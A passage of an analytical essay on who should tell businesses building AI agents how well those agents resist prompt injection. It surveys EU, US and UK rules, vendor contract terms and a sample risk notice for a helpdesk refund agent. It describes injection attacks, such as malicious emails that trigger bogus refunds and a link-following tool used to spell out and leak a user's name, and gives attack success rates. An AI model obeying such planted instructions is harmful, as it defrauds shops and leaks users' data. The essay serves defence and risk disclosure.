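The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties begin on December 11, 2027. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

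This probably doesn't apply to the agent builder, though it would be very useful to the helpdesk firm if it did. The act covers products and any remote processing that a product needs and that was designed by or for its manufacturer. A coding tool that a developer installs on a laptop is a product, and the model behind it probably counts as remote processing if the same company runs it. A service that customers use only through a browser generally falls outside the act, so whether a vendor has to warn its customers can depend on whether they installed anything.

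The definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include prompt injection, since it covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CVE rules, it doesn't exclude ways around an imperfect defence. But the reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. EchoLeak wouldn't have triggered that duty, because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft knew of no attacks. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. This would cover a flaw like EchoLeak if the affected product is in scope.

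If the helpdesk firm sells shops an app to install, it becomes a manufacturer with duties of its own. From December 2027 it will have to take due care when it chooses other companies' components, and report any vulnerability it finds in one to its maker. It is unclear whether a model that the firm reaches through someone else's service counts as a component. If it does, the firm will have to report any vulnerability it finds in the model to a vendor that may not have to do the same for the firm.

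### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a vendor's servers, so it covers hosted models more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer, and from the manufacturer of a component that caused the defect.

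But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A shop that loses £500 to bogus refunds has no claim. If an agent follows instructions in a malicious email and destroys a customer's personal photos, the customer might have a claim, possibly against both the company that sold the agent and the model's developer.

The directive doesn't require anyone to warn integrators in advance. It lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, so a vendor might have to hand over its internal attack results after someone has been harmed. Clear warnings can also help a manufacturer, because courts consider a product's instructions when they decide whether it was defective. A vendor therefore has some reason to warn its customers voluntarily.

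### The United States

No general federal law requires a model developer or platform vendor to tell integrators how well a model resists prompt injection. In January 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre within NIST, asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents, including against indirect injection. That request imposes no duties. It could lead to better guidance, but NIST's guidance on AI security is voluntary.

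California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attacker would have to obtain around 20 million bogus £40 refunds in a single incident to cause that much damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also covers very large harms.

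Deception law is more relevant to ordinary customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A platform vendor that advertised an agent as "99% resistant to prompt injection" would take a similar risk if its only evidence came from a different model, or from a test with safeguards that its customers don't get.

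The same law gives a vendor little reason to publish anything about injection, because a half-truth can be deceptive and making no claim carries much less legal risk. Only the FTC can enforce this statute, so the helpdesk firm would have to rely on its contract or on state law.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, but its government has written the closest official description of what the helpdesk firm needs. Under its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should tell "system operators" about security threats the developers can't resolve. System operators include companies that build a model into their own systems. Developers should also share their security test results and help operators assess a change of model, for example by offering early access or letting them stay on a particular version.

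These provisions cover prompt injection well, but the code is voluntary, so a platform vendor can ignore it without penalty. The NCSC's agent guidance is also voluntary and mostly advises organisations that use agents. UK law does prohibit misleading advertising to businesses, so integrators there have much the same protection as in the US.

### Who must tell whom?

The last column assumes that the helpdesk firm uses a hosted agent builder from a vendor that buys in its model.

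| Rule | Who must tell whom | What | Applies from | Does it help the helpdesk firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Model developers must tell companies that integrate the model | Annex XII items, capabilities and limitations | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Only on a broad reading of "integrate" |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 | Signatories must tell downstream providers | Necessary additional information, normally within 14 days | Voluntary commitment; Code published July 2025 | Same condition, and it must know the developer |
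| AI Act, Article 25(2) | The original provider must tell a company that gives its system a high-risk purpose | Known limitations and failure modes | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless it enters a high-risk field and the vendor allows it |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Suppliers must tell the provider of a high-risk system | Whatever it needs to comply, by written agreement | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless it enters a high-risk field |
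| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must tell authorities and affected users | Actively exploited vulnerabilities | September 2026 | Probably not, because the service is hosted |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody in advance; courts can order disclosure to a claimant | Evidence about the defect | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers must tell the public | Basic facts about the model; the largest also summarise catastrophic risks | January 2026 | Very little |
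| US deception law | Nobody has to volunteer information | Any claims must not mislead | Already in force | Only if the vendor makes a misleading claim |
| UK AI security code | Developers should tell system operators | Unresolved threats, test findings and help with model changes | January 2025, voluntary | Only if the vendor chooses to follow it |

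## Who should tell the integrator, and what should they say?

The platform vendor should tell the integrator about prompt injection, because the vendor knows which model and safeguards the integrator gets and usually has a contract with the integrator. But the vendor needs test results from the model's developer, and only the integrator knows how much damage its agent could do.

### The case for model developers

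Developers can test a model on a larger scale than any customer can, and every company that uses the model can benefit from their tests. If a thousand integrators tested it separately, they would mostly repeat one another's work.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives developers much of this role. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes an example in which an attacker uses injection to get personal data out of a company's chatbot. CoSAI holds the developer accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, CoSAI's announcement of the framework, also makes developers responsible for disclosing weaknesses discovered later.

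A model developer knows its own model much better than it knows other companies' products. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser in 31.5% of attempts against the model alone, but in only 0.5% with Anthropic's full safeguards. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, because the API doesn't include those safeguards. A platform vendor that adds its own filters could end up almost anywhere between the two rates, and Anthropic may be unable to find out where. According to its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally has no access to what customers send or receive through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

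### The case for platform vendors

A platform vendor knows which model and filters are running and can test them together. One test can cover every customer with a similar agent.

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its June 2026 brief that security guidance should fit each company and the layers it controls. On an agent platform, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for its agent's standing instructions and the platform vendor responsible for the prompts that plan the agent's work and call its tools. If the helpdesk agent is too quick to call the refund tool, the cause could be a vendor prompt that the helpdesk firm has never seen.

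Even so, CoSAI asks little of such vendors. The minimum evidence it asks of a model developer includes the results of simulated attacks and a list of software components. An agent platform provider must at least describe how agents behave, explain how people can override them, and supply a security audit. A vendor could provide all three without naming its model or giving an attack success rate. If the agent builder counted as a finished software service instead, the vendor would have to supply whatever evidence applied to any part of its product.

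Platform vendors also don't know what is at stake for each customer. The same agent builder might run one agent that pays refunds and another that suggests recipes, and a 3% attack success rate would matter far more for the refund agent.

### The case for leaving it to integrators

An injection does harm only through the tools and data an agent has, and the integrator chose those. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attack with little effect on a tightly restricted agent could leak data from one with broad access. Restricting an agent's access also works whichever model is running. *AI Insights Prompt Risks*, guidance on the UK government's website, says readers are responsible for protecting their own systems, even where vendors' products resist attacks well.

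Customers are also likely to blame the company they deal with. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy. A shop that loses money to bogus refunds will complain to the helpdesk firm first, regardless of who trained the model.

Vendors have an obvious interest in this position. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that when its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, vendors almost universally replied that it wasn't their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection as out of scope.

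But to decide whether a person should check refunds, the helpdesk firm needs to know how often attacks succeed as well as what they cost.

### Passing the facts down

These arguments conflict only if one company has to do everything. Each company has facts that the others lack, so each should pass them to the next company in the chain. The developer should tell the platform vendor how the model performed and where it is weak. The platform vendor should pass this on to the integrator, along with what it knows about its own product. The integrator should set limits and tell its users about them.

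A company that is both developer and platform vendor, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, should supply both parts. If a shop's procurement rules determine the model, the shop should give the integrator whatever its supplier has disclosed.

The platform vendor should be the integrator's point of contact, even though it is the least reliable source in the chain because the company that sold it the model may have told it little. The helpdesk firm can't question a developer whose name it doesn't know. The vendor can at least tell the firm that it asked and was refused an answer.

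### Where the cloud comparison fails

Companies that moved their software to the cloud faced a similar argument over who was responsible for security. The industry settled on "shared responsibility". As Security Boulevard explains, the provider secures the cloud itself, including the buildings and hardware, and the customer secures what it puts there, including its data, passwords and settings. Security Boulevard recommends the same arrangement for AI, and CoSAI has built a detailed version.

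The arrangement works for cloud computing because a customer can usually see and configure the part it is responsible for. Suppose a shop stores its order records in the cloud and accidentally makes the folder public. The shop can see the mistake on a settings page and correct it in a minute. It is fair to hold the shop responsible because it could have found the mistake.

The helpdesk firm has no such page showing how well its agent resists injection. The model, its reasoning setting and the vendor's filters all affect whether an email can trigger a refund, and the vendor can change any of them. CoSAI partly concedes this. For finished AI services, it makes customers responsible for choosing the model "if offered", and it lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour as a risk.

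A cloud provider that lets one customer's programs read another's has broken a promise, but no model developer promises that its model will resist every injection. When 1% of attacks succeed, the model may be working as well as anyone claimed, so the comparison with cloud providers doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

The cloud arrangement suggests that it is unfair to make anyone responsible for a risk they can neither see nor change. A platform vendor that wants the helpdesk firm to carry the risk of injection should therefore tell the firm enough to manage it. A vendor that insists on secrecy could instead offer to cover some of the losses.

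### What can the helpdesk firm do alone?

The firm's best defence is its refund limit, because it works on any model, but something other than the model has to enforce it. If the agent builder only lets the firm write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions, a clever email might get the model to ignore that rule. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits that an attacker can't override by manipulating what the model reads. The vendor should say which of its settings are enforced by software and which are only instructions to the model. If the vendor offers no enforced limit, the firm can ask each shop to set one in its payment system.

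The firm can also require a person to approve refunds, but people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such approvals can create an illusion of oversight.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people look harder at fewer, larger decisions. So the firm should approve small refunds automatically and send a person only the large ones. A £400 refund is also easier to judge than a line of code. The firm still needs the vendor's software to hold the refund until someone approves it, and to show that person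 the whole email, including any white text.

Telling staff to be vigilant is a poor substitute. When Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, the help page advised users to monitor the agent for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was unfair to ask this of ordinary users. He also credited Anthropic with being honest that its defences might fail.

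His objection applies even more strongly to the shop. An assistant who sees a £40 refund for a late parcel has no reason to find it suspicious, because the agent pays refunds like that all day. The firm could instead give the assistant a job with a clear answer, such as comparing the day's refunds with the day's returned parcels.

Keeping private data away from untrusted content is harder for a helpdesk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an email agent read only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved addresses. A helpdesk has to read email from strangers, but the firm could let its agent reply only to the address on the order it is discussing. If an attacker then asked for another shopper's history, the agent would send it to that shopper.

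That defence fails if the agent has another way to send data out, which the firm may not recognise. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes how Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through a tool that was only supposed to read web pages. The tool could follow links on pages it had already read. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by opening one link for each letter, so the site's records revealed the name. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. A list of the agent's permissions would have described the tool as read-only, so the firm would have depended on the vendor to find the gap.

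### How far do the firm's own tests get it?

VentureBeat advises companies to attack their own agents before launch, set a pass mark in advance, and not release an agent that misses it. Each company should do this itself, because nobody else will test its exact instructions and tools.

Detecting a change in the model takes much more work than a launch test. Suppose a new model raises the attack success rate from 2% to 4%. At the usual 5% significance level, the integrator would need to run about 1,100 attacks before the change and another 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would also need to know when the model changed to know which results to compare.

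The computing cost is modest. Willison reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email attacks to his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and paid $500 for the tokens it used to handle 6,000 attempts. At that price, 2,200 attacks would cost about $180. Writing attacks worth sending costs more, and an outside tester or the platform vendor can do it far better than a firm with a handful of staff.

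Testing can also cause trouble with suppliers. Google suspended Irarrázaval's account for receiving so many emails. OpenAI's services agreement restricts customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and an injection test may well do that. The helpdesk firm should get written permission from its platform vendor before testing, and the vendor should offer a test copy of the agent that can't pay real money.

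### What do commercial terms promise?

The firm could try to get the information it needs by contract. VentureBeat suggests that buyers ask for proof of testing by an adaptive attacker and by someone outside the company. It also tells them to confirm in writing which attack success rate applies to their integration. A bank could insist on such terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard ones.

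Those standard terms mostly put the risk on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases and payments, and require them to set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such documents, dates these duties to September 30. Someone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT is "solely responsible" for its instructions, its connections to other services and the output based on them. The terms don't mention prompt injection or commit OpenAI to telling customers when the model changes.

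OpenAI's services agreement for businesses promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate. A new model that was more capable but easier to hijack might not count as a reduction. Even if it did, five business days would be too short for the GitLab customers who needed months to review a new model.

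The helpdesk firm wouldn't recover much by suing afterwards either. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a liability cap tied to the customer's previous 12 months of spending. If the firm paid its vendor £200 a month under a similar cap, it could recover at most about £2,400, however much its shops had lost.

Anthropic's terms are similar. Customers who reach Claude through a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock accept that Anthropic isn't responsible for the marketplace and that changes there may materially affect them. Those terms don't mention prompt injection or promise notice of a new model either. The *K12 Terms*, which cover schools, leave customers to judge where a person should review the model's output. The *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, had the same clause.

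OpenAI can't know whether a customer has given an agent £50 or £50,000 to spend, so it makes sense for the customer to set the limit. But a customer can't provide the oversight "appropriate to the task" that OpenAI's terms require without some idea of how often the agent will be hijacked.

At least one platform vendor gives better notice than these contracts require. Workato's *AI model versions* lists each model that customers can use to run its agents. When a model approaches retirement, customers have 30 days to test a replacement. Workato moves their agents automatically two weeks before the retirement date, and it emails customers 30, 14 and 7 days before the move. For GPT-4.1, which was due to retire on October 14, 2026, the automatic move would have fallen on September 30 and the first email on August 31.

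Workato also checks new models before offering them, but the checks it lists cover capacity, performance, reliability and quality, not resistance to prompt injection. Its customers therefore know when to retest their agents, but they don't get a security result to start from.

### What should the notice contain?

A usable notice has six items. The platform vendor should send all of them, although some of the facts come from the developer.

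| Item | Who supplies the facts | How they reach the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name, or a confidential code for it | Platform vendor | Metadata with every answer; AI bill of materials |
| Attack success rate for this kind of agent, with the safeguards it has | Platform vendor for the whole system, developer for the model alone | Written notice |
| Worst model that a router or fallback may use | Platform vendor | Written notice; AI bill of materials |
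| Known unsafe uses | Developer and platform vendor | Written notice; warning on the screen where the integrator connects a tool |
| Notice before a change | Developer tells the vendor, which tells the integrator | Email and a public or customer-only change log |
| Alert about a serious attack | Whoever confirms the attack tells the vendor, which tells the integrator | Email to a named security contact |

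An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI product. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether they run a component with a known flaw. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for such lists, can already describe AI models. If the helpdesk firm had an AI bill of materials for its agent builder, then when a serious attack on a model became public, the firm could check in seconds whether that model was on the list.

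The list shows which models might answer, but the firm needs response metadata, the technical details that arrive with an answer, to know which one did. Model developers' APIs commonly include the model's name in this metadata, so a platform vendor often already has the name and only needs to pass it on. The firm could then sort its logs and test results by model and name the right one when it reports an attack.

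A vendor that won't reveal the model's name could send a code such as "H-12" instead. The code should change whenever the vendor changes the model, its reasoning setting or the filters around it. The integrator couldn't look up H-12 in a system card, but it could tell when its own tests had gone out of date. The vendor could reveal the name to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

### What difference would a number make?

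An attack success rate is useful to the firm only if it could change a decision, and here it could. Suppose one of the firm's shops receives 1,000 malicious emails a month, each successful one costs £50, and a person could check every refund for £500 a month. These figures are invented. If p is the attack success rate, the expected monthly loss without checks is

1,000 × p × £50 = £50,000 × p

The checks cost less than the losses whenever p is above 1%. At the 0.5% that Claude Opus 4.5 had in the Arena, the shop would lose £250 a month and shouldn't pay for full checking. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, it would lose £4,250 a month, so full checking would be worth paying for. Without a rate, the shop has to guess and could easily waste money on checks or lose more by skipping them.

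The sum overstates how well checking works, since a tired person won't catch every bogus refund. It also depends on the number of malicious emails, which the firm can only estimate. But it would be enough to know whether the rate is well above or well below 1%.

### A sample notice

The helpdesk firm's vendor could send something like this. The company, codes and figures are invented, and the rates follow the reporting rules set out earlier.

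> **Prompt injection notice for refund agents, December 1, 2026.** Your agent runs on configuration H-12, which uses two models. Model A answers about 90% of emails. Model B answers the rest, mostly short and simple ones, and takes over when Model A is unavailable. Your log shows which model wrote each answer, and we will tell you the models' names if you sign our confidentiality agreement. In November 2026 an outside tester emailed attacks to a copy of our standard refund agent, with our filters on and both models using medium reasoning. The tester made 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios on each model, and could rewrite an attack after it failed. The agent tried to pay an unauthorised refund in 12 of 2,000 attempts on Model A (0.6%) and 60 of 2,000 on Model B (3%). We suggest planning for 3%, though a more skilled attacker may succeed more often. The agent should not pay more than £50 without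 a person's approval, or write to any address except the one on the order. Our software enforces both limits if you switch them on under "Agent permissions". We will email you 30 days before we change a model, a reasoning setting or a filter, or within one working day after an urgent security fix. If we confirm an attack that could make your agent pay refunds or leak data, we will email your security contact within 72 hours and tell you what to switch off, even if we have no fix yet.

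The worst-model figure changes whether it is worth checking every refund. The average across both models is 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.84%, below the 1% at which the checks start to pay for themselves. But an attacker who notices that short emails work better can aim for Model B. At 3%, the shop's expected loss would be £1,500 a month, three times the cost of the checks.

The notice also states that the tester attacked the vendor's standard agent. A firm that has rewritten that agent's instructions or added tools should run a smaller test of its own.

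Shops need a much shorter version because they can't change the model or the filters. The firm could tell them: "Some emails can trick the agent into paying refunds. It can pay up to £50 at a time and £150 a day without asking you. Please check the refund list every evening against the parcels you have received." The shop then knows the most it can lose and what it can do about it, which answers Willison's objection.

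### Can small vendors afford this?

A three-person platform vendor can't hire Gray Swan to test for prompt injection every time it changes a model. But it already knows which models it uses, how its router chooses between them and which limits its software enforces. Those facts take little effort to share, and the integrator can act on them without an attack success rate.

The test is the expensive part. A small vendor could start by passing on the developer's results for the model alone and adding, "We have not tested our own platform." VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface as untested if the vendor has published no rate for it, so the vendor would only be admitting what a careful buyer would already assume. The vendor could also cut the cost by routing to fewer models, since each one needs its own test.

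The cost might still push some vendors towards the largest developers, which publish the most results. That would reduce competition, but customers would benefit if their vendor chose a model because its resistance to prompt injection was well documented.

### Would a low number make integrators careless?

None of the 6,000 attempts on Irarrázaval's assistant got it to reveal its secret, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 0% attack success rate. Willison found the result impressive but still wouldn't recommend a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

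The sample notice deals with this by giving instructions that apply whatever the rate is. The firm should keep its £50 limit even if the next test finds no successful attacks, because the limit has few drawbacks and the test may have missed something. Leaving the rate out wouldn't necessarily make integrators more careful, since many would rely on the vendor's reassuring summary instead.

Comparing notices from two vendors could also mislead a firm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security issues have no standard benchmark, so the difference between one vendor's 0.6% and another's 2% may reflect different tests. Until there is a common test, the firm should use a notice mainly to decide what its agent may do, and be cautious about using it to choose a vendor.

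### Would notice slow down upgrades?

A 30-day wait before every change could leave customers exposed to an attack that a new model would have stopped.

That is why the sample notice lets the vendor make an urgent fix first and explain it afterwards. For other changes, the vendor can let willing customers switch first, as GitLab's design does. Anthropic also staggered the change when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It switched individual and team plans first. Customers on its Enterprise plan kept their existing setting so that administrators could review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify them before switching.

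A vendor that updates its model several times a day, as Cursor does, could instead repeat the same test weekly and alert customers whenever the result is clearly worse than the rate in its last notice.
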